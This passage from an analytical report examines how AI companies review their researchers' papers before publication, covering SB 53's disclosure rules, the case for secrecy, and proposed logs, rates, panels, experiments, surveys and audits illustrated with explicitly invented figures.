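An approval system can record that a manager refused a paper, but it won't contain reasons that people give only in conversation. Samy Bengio, for example, read the criticisms of *Stochastic Parrots* aloud to Gebru because Kacholia had told him not to send them. If a manager refuses a paper in conversation before the authors submit it, the system may not record the refusal either.

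Google's 2021 report describes the Health Ethics Cafe, an informal forum where employees can raise ethical questions about health research and products at any stage. The forum passes the hardest cases to a formal committee. If a researcher drops a study after a discussion at the Cafe, the committee may never hear of it, and a count of the committee's decisions would then omit the study.

Reviewers may object to a paper for several reasons at once. Suppose a paper shows how to extract private text from a company's model. Reviewers might worry that it would help attackers, reveal what was in the training data, invite a lawsuit and embarrass the company. If the approval form has space for one reason and the lawyer fills it in, the company will record a legal objection. Its yearly figures would then understate how often the risk of misuse played a part, and might not include reputation at all,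 since few reviewers would cite embarrassment when they could cite a legal risk.

In 2021, Google's most senior AI review council decided that research on large language models could "continue cautiously", but that the company should not launch one without a full review under the AI Principles. A researcher told to be cautious might choose a safer subject or leave out a finding, and logs would not record this kind of deterrence.

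Google Cloud's reviewers turned down a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed the decision in 2020. After a related committee rejected many custom projects of the same kind, the company paused all such work. Employees then had little reason to propose more of it, so refusals would probably have fallen even though the policy had become stricter. The same can happen with papers when a company rules out a subject.

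Legal privilege could explain why a company wouldn't release comments like those Google's lawyers made on Carlini's paper. In the United States, privilege generally protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and a company that publishes them may lose the protection. It's a weaker reason for withholding the number of papers that lawyers changed, because privilege protects the communications and not the underlying facts. A company may worry more that someone suing it would see the number and demand the drafts.

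### Which cases reach the press

Most of the known cases at Google, OpenAI and Meta became public because someone was unhappy, so uneventful reviews and edits that authors quietly accepted remain hidden.

Suppose a company's reviewers read 500 papers in a year, clear 400 unchanged and alter 100. Researchers accept the edits to 90 of the altered papers and complain about the edits to the other ten. If reporters learn of half the complaints, the public hears about five papers. Dividing five by 500 gives an alteration rate of 1 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. A reader who knows only those five cases may also think that review usually leads to a dispute, although it did so for only 2 percent of the papers.

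Leaving out uneventful reviews exaggerates how much conflict there is, while leaving out cases where researchers quietly comply understates how often companies change papers. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different estimates.

The timing of coverage also depends on conflict. Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023, and many employees signed the clause as a condition of being hired, so it had probably bound some of them for years before the resignations brought it to reporters' attention. The number of articles is misleading too, because International Business Times, Wilkins and The A.V. Club all relied on the Washington Post's report and don't independently confirm it. Breese's interview with Liguori adds more, because Liguori is named and was subject to the clause.

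Companies' own accounts are selective in the opposite direction, favoring refusals that make the company look principled. Google's 2021 report describes two refusals at length, one of the creditworthiness product and one of a general-purpose facial recognition service. In both cases, Google gave up business for ethical reasons. The public therefore hears about refusals like these and refusals that angered employees, but may never hear about a routine refusal of an ordinary paper.

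### What California requires

A company is more likely to count its review outcomes if an outside body asks for the figures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires AI developers to disclose a good deal about safety, but not about their review of papers. It covers companies that train general-purpose AI models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places additional duties on those with revenues above $500 million a year.

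The large companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every company the law covers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

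SB 53 allows companies to redact the documents they publish under this section, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Companies must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The wording is unchanged in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

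Reputation isn't one of the permitted reasons for removing material. The rule covers only documents that a company publishes to comply with that section of the law, so it doesn't apply to research papers. If it did, Google would have needed another justification for removing YouTube from the paper on recommender systems, and it would have had to tell readers that something was missing.

A safety result can therefore come under different rules depending on where it appears. A company may include the required information in a system card, but it must then explain any redactions to it. The redaction rule wouldn't apply if the company published the same result only in a research paper. The law's text doesn't make clear whether the rule also covers information in a system card that the law doesn't require.

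Even for the required documents, the rule applies only to redactions, so a company that has to publish just a summary can leave out a good deal without redacting anything. A separate provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies don't have to send the unredacted information to anyone, though the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

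SB 53 also restricts contracts that silence employees. A company may not prevent staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's safety rules. The protection applies only to reports made to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It wouldn't help a researcher who wanted to tell a newspaper that lawyers had deleted a finding about copyright.

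An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. The audits wouldn't have covered papers either, but they would have let outsiders examine the companies' internal records.

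### The case for secrecy

The mere fact that a company refused to publish a paper can reveal information. If a company announced that it had blocked a paper on a new way to train models cheaply, competitors would learn what it was working on and that it considered the result valuable. If it announced that it had blocked a paper because the work was dangerous, an attacker could learn where to look from the subject alone.

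The risk of helping attackers or competitors is a strong argument against publishing the titles or subjects of refused papers, but a weak one against publishing yearly totals. Suppose a company reported that 900 papers had entered review and that it had refused 14, nine to protect trade secrets, three because of danger and two for other reasons. An attacker would learn that three papers had been considered dangerous, but nothing about their contents. Competitors already know that the company protects its trade secrets, so they would learn little.

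Totals can reveal more when they are small or broken down in detail. "One paper refused, on cryptography" would reveal almost as much as announcing the discovery. A jump from two dangerous papers one year to 30 the next would also suggest that the company had found something important, though not what it was. These are good reasons to publish only a single figure for the whole company, and to wait some months before doing so. They don't justify withholding the figure altogether, except perhaps at a company with so few papers that colleagues could guess which one it referred to.

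California has accepted this reasoning for more sensitive information. From 2027, SB 53 requires its Office of Emergency Services to report anonymised, combined information each year on critical safety incidents, including deaths caused by a developer losing control of a model. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly ones must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If California can safely publish combined figures on such incidents, a company should be able to do the same for refused papers.

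The companies have also made announcements that were much more revealing than outcome figures would be. Anthropic and OpenAI had a practical reason to disclose the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, but their statement gave attackers far more useful information than a yearly total of refused papers would.

A company may have a better reason to keep its totals private: it would be the first to publish them. If it reported refusing 5 percent of its papers, critics could call that censorship, while a competitor that refused 20 percent and published no figures would escape attention. The first company might also look worse only because it kept better records or let its researchers write drafts that others would have stopped earlier. Requiring all large developers to report totals on the same terms would remove much of this disadvantage, but SB 53 does not require this.

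## Which measurements would show whether review changes anything?

An AI company could calculate how often its review blocks, delays or alters papers from six entries for each paper. Finding out whether reviewers intervened in the right papers takes further tests, some of them expensive. The example here uses made-up figures for a company whose researchers send 400 papers to review in one year, but the formulas would work for a real company.

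### The minimum log

For each paper, the log needs:

1. The date when the authors were ready to release it. They enter this themselves and attach the draft as it stood that day.
2. The date when they submitted it for review.
3. The decision and its date, or a note that the authors withdrew the paper. If managers reverse a decision, as Google's did with *Stochastic Parrots*, the log keeps both.
4. The reasons. Reviewers tick all that apply, from danger to reputation, and the authors can add one they suspect.
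5. The grade of the most serious change: 0 for none, 1 for a correction, 2 for tone, 3 for a cut to useful content and 4 for a lost finding or conclusion.
6. The date when the paper came out, if it did.

An ordinary approval system probably doesn't record the ready date or the grade. Without the ready date, a company would miss any weeks that authors spend negotiating with lawyers or policy staff before formally submitting a paper.

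Apparently no one has published a proposal for AI companies to keep such a log. The closest proposal concerns US intelligence agencies' review of what their former employees write. In 2022, the Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* proposed that agencies record each submission's author, title, date, type and length, which agencies read it, when they gave a substantive response, and a summary of that response. It also proposed that they document their reasons for censoring anything. Judging by the answers to the Institute's records requests, many agencies didn't have even basic statistics.

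The proposed fields include neither the date a paper was ready nor the date it was released, so they would show how long an agency took to answer but not how long readers waited. The Knight Institute also wanted the government to publish the whole database, one row per submission, with authors' names removed and titles withheld until publication. If an AI company published a database like this, outsiders could often match a row's date and length to a paper that appeared soon afterwards, a problem that yearly totals avoid.

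### From the log to rates

At the invented company, reviewers clear 320 papers unchanged, alter 60, delay 12 and block five, and authors abandon three. Each paper counts once, under its most serious outcome, so the 12 delayed papers came out late but with their text unchanged.

| Rate | Formula | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | (altered + delayed + blocked + abandoned) ÷ papers that entered review | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% |
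| Blocked | blocked ÷ papers that entered review | 5 ÷ 400 = 1.25% |
| Altered, by grade | papers altered at that grade ÷ papers that entered review | Grade 1: 34 (8.5%); grade 2: 14 (3.5%); grade 3: 9 (2.25%); grade 4: 3 (0.75%) |
| Changed by hazard review | (altered for danger + blocked for danger) ÷ papers that entered review | (6 + 1) ÷ 400 = 1.75% |
| Lost | (blocked + abandoned + deterred) ÷ (papers that entered review + deterred) | (5 + 3 + 15) ÷ (400 + 15) = 5.5% |

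Twelve of this company's altered papers, or 3 percent of the total, were graded as having lost a finding or something else a reader could have used. A critic could also accurately say that the company interferes with a fifth of its papers, and its spokesperson that it blocks about one in 80, but neither figure measures how much readers missed.

Danger was the reason for intervention in seven of the 80 affected papers, so a defence of the company's review based on dangerous research would apply to about one intervention in eleven.

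The last rate in the table includes 15 projects that researchers never submitted because they feared the review. These projects count in both the numerator and the denominator, since they would otherwise have entered review. Including them raises the share of lost work from 2 percent to 5.5 percent. The log doesn't record unsubmitted projects, so the company has to estimate their number from a survey.

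### Delays, and papers still waiting

A paper's wait runs from its ready date to its release date, but it should end when reviewers finish if the authors then choose to hold the paper for a conference. The company ranks all 400 papers from shortest wait to longest and places the eight that were never released last. The median wait is six days. The 90th percentile is 45 days, meaning that nine in ten papers came out within that time. If the company left out the eight unreleased papers, it could improve its figures by blocking its slowest papers.

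Every paper waits a little, so the company also needs a cut-off for calling one delayed. Suppose it uses 14 days, the notice that Google said it required in 2020. The 12 papers counted as delayed took longer than that, and so did 40 of the altered ones. Review therefore delayed 52 papers that eventually came out, or 13 percent of the total, but the tally by most serious outcome counts only the 12, or 3 percent.

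The company can easily understate delays by leaving out papers that are still waiting when it compiles its figures, because slow papers are more likely to be among them. Suppose it does this on December 31, when 370 of the 400 papers are out, reviewers have blocked four, authors have abandoned two and 24 are still waiting. If the company looks only at the 370 papers that are out, of which 340 (92 percent) came out within 14 days, it will report a 90th percentile of two weeks or less.

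A better method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, counts each paper for as long as the company has been able to watch it:

1. Within 14 days, 340 of the 400 papers came out. That leaves 60, or 15 percent.
2. Of those 60, 12 arrived so late in the year that they haven't yet waited 45 days. The company sets them aside for this step. Of the other 48, 16 came out between day 15 and day 45, which leaves two-thirds.
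3. Two-thirds of 15 percent is 10 percent. An estimated 90 percent of papers therefore come out within 45 days.

The method assumes that papers from late in the year fare like earlier ones, which would be wrong if the company had tightened its rules in the autumn. It also can't show how many of the waiting papers reviewers will block. As of December 31, the final blocked rate could be anywhere from 1 percent (only the four papers already blocked) to 7 percent (those four and all 24 waiting papers).

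A simpler option is for the company to follow every paper for 12 months after submission, then publish the figures for that year's submissions, with a separate line for papers still undecided. Papers held indefinitely would then appear in the figures even if nobody had formally refused them.

### Why the rates can't show whether review works

The intervention rate doesn't measure what share of dangerous papers reviewers catch, so a low rate doesn't mean they did almost nothing. Hazard review changed only 1.75 percent of the invented company's 400 papers. Suppose an independent panel reads all the drafts and judges ten of them dangerous. If the reviewers had changed six of the ten and cleared the other four, they caught 60 percent. If the panel had judged only those six dangerous, the reviewers would have caught them all, and if it had judged 60 dangerous, including those six, they would have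 caught 10 percent. The intervention rate would be 1.75 percent in all three cases.

Advice given early can also lower the rate. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that research leaders consider possible harms while a project is still an idea, so that journals and conferences rarely need to withhold a paper. A company will have few dangerous drafts to change if it follows this advice well, but also if it deters its researchers from difficult subjects.

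A high intervention rate doesn't prove that review is useful either. The invented company intervenes in 80 of its 400 papers. If it picked those 80 at random, they would include, on average, two of the ten dangerous papers. So if its review catches only two of the ten, it is doing no better than chance.

Review may change a dangerous paper without making it safer. If lawyers only correct a legal term in a paper that explains how to attack a power station, the log will list the paper as altered, but it will be as dangerous as before. The panel should therefore judge the published version as well as the draft.

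### Comparing drafts with published versions

The easiest of the stronger tests is to compare each draft with the published paper. The company already has both texts, and a careful reader might need an hour or two per paper. But authors also revise in response to co-authors and conference reviewers, so the company should keep the versions from just before and just after internal review.

The seriousness of the differences is hard to grade. In *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study, reviewers compared researchers' registered plans with their later manuscripts and judged whether each discrepancy was negligible, minor or major. Their agreement was poor, with some calling a missing detail negligible where others called it minor. The study concluded that the original method couldn't reliably assess how serious discrepancies were.

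A company could expect the same trouble with grades 2 and 3. It would do better to ask readers narrower questions, such as whether a number or a product's name is missing from one version, or whether a warning is weaker in one. Two people could answer separately, without knowing which version came first, and the company could work out the grade from their answers. This test would still miss anything authors softened before writing the first draft.

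### Asking a second panel

The invented company's 60 percent is only as reliable as the panel behind it. The best evidence on how reliable such panels are comes from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where the organisers secretly sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on about 35 percent.

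The two sets of committees agreed much less about ethics. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of fewer than one, so the flags weren't arbitrary. Reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, and a company could reduce this problem with clearer instructions.

Specialists disagree too. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four student projects that someone might misuse. The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four points on a five-point scale. Two experts who had read the same project agreed on only about 60 percent of the possible safety measures.

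Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on spreading viruses to crops through insects wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all such experts would agree with them, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24 percent chance of including nobody who wants to stop the project. A company would need a panel of 11 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such expert. Greene and colleagues caution that their results may exaggerate disagreement in practice, because the experts worked alone, couldn't question the researchers and saw projects chosen for being neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous.

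A company should also be wary of reporting that its panel and its reviewers "agreed on 95 percent of papers". Two people who each object to a random 2.5 percent of papers will agree on about 95 percent, because both approve nearly everything. The overlap among papers that drew an objection, such as the three shared flags at NeurIPS, is much more informative.

Reading all 400 drafts twice would be expensive, so the company may want to show the panel only a sample. Suppose the panel reads the 80 affected papers and a random 80 of the 320 that reviewers cleared. There is nearly a one in three chance that it reads none of the four missed papers, and the company would then report that its reviewers had caught everything.

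A second panel has another drawback, which NeurIPS largely avoided by normally accepting a paper when its committees disagreed. A company worried about dangerous details would have to hold the paper until someone resolved the disagreement, and by then more people would have seen those details.

### Submitting test manuscripts

Planting a known problem in a paper removes the doubt about which papers are dangerous. Medical editors have tried this with ordinary scientific mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, three test papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, or 29 percent. Short training courses made little difference.

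An AI company's reviewers might do better, since they look for a few specific things, or worse, since many of them are not specialists in the paper's subject. To find out without creating a new danger, the company could put attack instructions in a test paper for a flaw that everyone has since fixed. The test should record what reviewers noticed as well as their decision, because a reviewer might send the paper back for its tone without noticing the attack instructions.

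The same method could test whether reviewers protect the company's image. Two teams of reviewers would receive drafts that differ only in whether the model with an embarrassing weakness is the company's own or a competitor's. If reviewers repeatedly asked for gentler wording in the draft about the company's model, concerns about legal accuracy or scientific quality would not explain the difference well. This would be the most direct test here of the kind of complaint that Google's researchers made in 2020.

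The main practical difficulty is keeping the test secret, because reviewers at a company know many of its research teams and would be suspicious of a paper from one they had never heard of. A real team would have to lend its name and spend perhaps weeks writing a plausible paper. Reviewers who later learned about the test might suspect for a while that any paper was another one.

### Randomly assigning papers to light or full review

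A company can measure what its extra reviewers add by randomly choosing which papers they see. This would be reckless with dangerous papers, but most papers aren't dangerous. Suppose the next year the invented company uses a questionnaire to classify 300 of its papers as low-risk. It randomly assigns 150 to a light review, in which one person checks for trade secrets, and 150 to the full review by lawyers, policy staff and communications staff.

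The full review alters 24 papers (16 percent) and the light one alters nine (6 percent). The groups should otherwise be similar, so the extra reviewers account for the difference of about ten percentage points, though with groups this small the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The company could then ask outside readers, who don't know which review each paper went through, whether the extra changes improved the papers. It could also compare how long each review delayed the papers.

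The company should assign papers to a review group only after authors submit them, because authors who expect a light review may write more freely. If someone sends a paper from the light group on to the lawyers, the analysis should still count it in the light group. Otherwise, the most troublesome papers will all end up in the other group.

NeurIPS told authors in its call for papers that it would run randomised experiments on its reviews, and an ethics board approved the 2021 experiment. A company could likewise tell its staff that it would run randomised experiments on its internal reviews.

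The experiment would measure the drawbacks of full review fairly well, but it might never detect the benefit if that benefit is preventing a very rare lawsuit or leak. It also can't measure the effect of full review on high-risk papers, because they all get it.

### Surveying staff about deterrence

The few public statements on deterrence disagree. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, saying that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Gao added that an average colleague doing the same work might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Both could be right about their own experience, so it would be better to ask everyone than to rely on a few accounts.

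A survey should ask researchers whether, in the past 12 months, they dropped or never began a project mainly because they expected reviewers to object. Those answers can be counted, unlike answers about a general "chilling effect". The survey should also offer other explanations, since researchers leave work unpublished when they lack time or consider it too minor. Expected delay should be counted separately, because the Partnership on AI notes that researchers may fear that a review will hold up their paper while someone else publishes first.

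Suppose the invented company has 200 researchers who lead projects, and 120 of them reply. The survey asks only about projects the respondent would have led, so that no project is counted twice. Respondents report nine such projects. If the other 80 researchers were deterred equally often, the total is 15, the number used above. If none of the 80 were deterred, the total is nine, and the share of lost work falls from 5.5 to 4.2 percent. If they were deterred twice as often, perhaps because they were also too nervous to reply, the total is 21 and the share rises to 6.9 percent.

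An outside organisation should run the survey, because people in a team of five may not believe their employer's promise of anonymity. In *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for openness about internal whistleblowing, an employee at an AI company describes feeling uncomfortable even asking about the reporting procedure.

### Outside audit

An auditor could check whether the log is accurate by reading the drafts and emails behind a sample of entries and asking authors whether the recorded reasons match what they were told. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes similar audits for safety research, with auditors who sign confidentiality agreements and see all of a company's unpublished work. Auditors could also compare the log with a register that lists projects when they start, like the ethics committees' files on clinical trials, and with counts of published papers before and after a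 rule change.

The public would learn only what the contract allowed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes disclosure options for outside assessments, ranging from a bare statement that one took place to detailed public reports. Another option is a clause that lets the company block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. That clause would help anyone counting refusals, because even a blocked assessment would leave a public record.

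*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 AI companies had committed in its framework to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. Some 2026 agreements go further, including METR's with Anthropic, but they cover model risks rather than the review of papers. An audit would also be the most intrusive of these tests, and it would miss refusals that nobody wrote down.

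### How much can a small number prove?

A company that reports no blocked papers may have lenient reviewers, or it may have been reviewing for too short a time to block one. If reviewers block each paper independently with probability *p*, the chance that they block none of *n* papers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so with no blocks in *n* papers, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular complication, provided that *n* is above 30.

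| Papers reviewed without a block | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 46 | 6.5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row applies to the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers. A company that reviews 400 papers a year would need to go seven and a half years without blocking one to support a claim that it blocks fewer than one in a thousand.

If the log is complete, the share of papers blocked that year is exactly zero. The limit applies to how strict the reviewers are in general, and so to what authors should expect next year.

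Rates based on small counts above zero are uncertain too. The invented company's five blocks in 400 papers are compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.9 percent, so a rise to eight the following year wouldn't be good evidence that reviewers had become stricter. The catch rate is even less certain, since six out of ten is compatible with anything from about 26 to 88 percent, even if the panel was right about every paper. Companies could get a usable figure by pooling several years of results or by pooling their test results with each other.

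### A table that a company could publish

The US government already publishes a count of some of its sensitive decisions about secrecy. When its agencies find a flaw in software, officials decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for hacking operations. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress each year how many flaws entered this review, how many the government disclosed and how many it excluded from review. The report is classified, but a public appendix gives the number of flaws disclosed and how many of those are known to have been fixed.

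The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which officials had considered in earlier years. It doesn't report how many were fixed, because the agencies don't collect that number. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the appendix also omits how many flaws officials reviewed or kept secret. Readers therefore can't check the government's earlier statement that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews, since 39 could be 91 percent of 43 or 10 percent of 390.

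An AI company could easily make the same mistake by publishing the number of papers it approved. It should also state how many papers skipped review, since the government exempts some software flaws from its own review, including those it buys under confidentiality agreements.

Some proposals to AI companies come close to asking for such figures. The Partnership on AI encouraged research leaders to discuss their review process publicly and share what they had learned. *Call on AI Companies* asks for outcome figures, staff trust levels and independent audits, but for whistleblowing systems. Extending that request to paper review would require few new ideas.

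The table below shows the invented company's figures for the year. To avoid exposing any paper, it lists no subjects, teams or months, and it appears 12 months after the year ends. It doesn't break down outcomes by reason, because a line for papers blocked as dangerous would contain a single paper. If a reason applied to fewer than five papers, the company would write "under 5". The table omits the panel's results because announcing that four dangerous papers had gone out unchanged would encourage people to look for them. An auditor could see those results instead.

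| Annual review figures (invented) | Papers | Share of papers reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Entered review | 400 | 100% |
| Cleared unchanged | 320 | 80% |
| Altered: corrections or tone | 48 | 12% |
| Altered: content or findings removed | 12 | 3% |
| Delayed more than 14 days, text unchanged | 12 | 3% |
| Blocked | 5 | 1.25% |
| Abandoned by the authors | 3 | 0.75% |
| Undecided after 12 months | 0 | 0% |
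| Reason, where a paper may have several: danger | 7 | 1.75% |
| Reason: trade secrets | 31 | 7.75% |
| Reason: legal exposure | 18 | 4.5% |
| Reason: scientific quality | 26 | 6.5% |
| Reason: reputation, according to reviewers | 12 | 3% |
| Reason: reputation, according to authors | 25 | 6.25% |
| Wait from ready to release | Median 6 days; 90th percentile 45 days | – |
| Released without review | 30 | Not among the 400 |
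| Projects never submitted for fear of review | About 15, from a survey that 60% answered | Not among the 400 |
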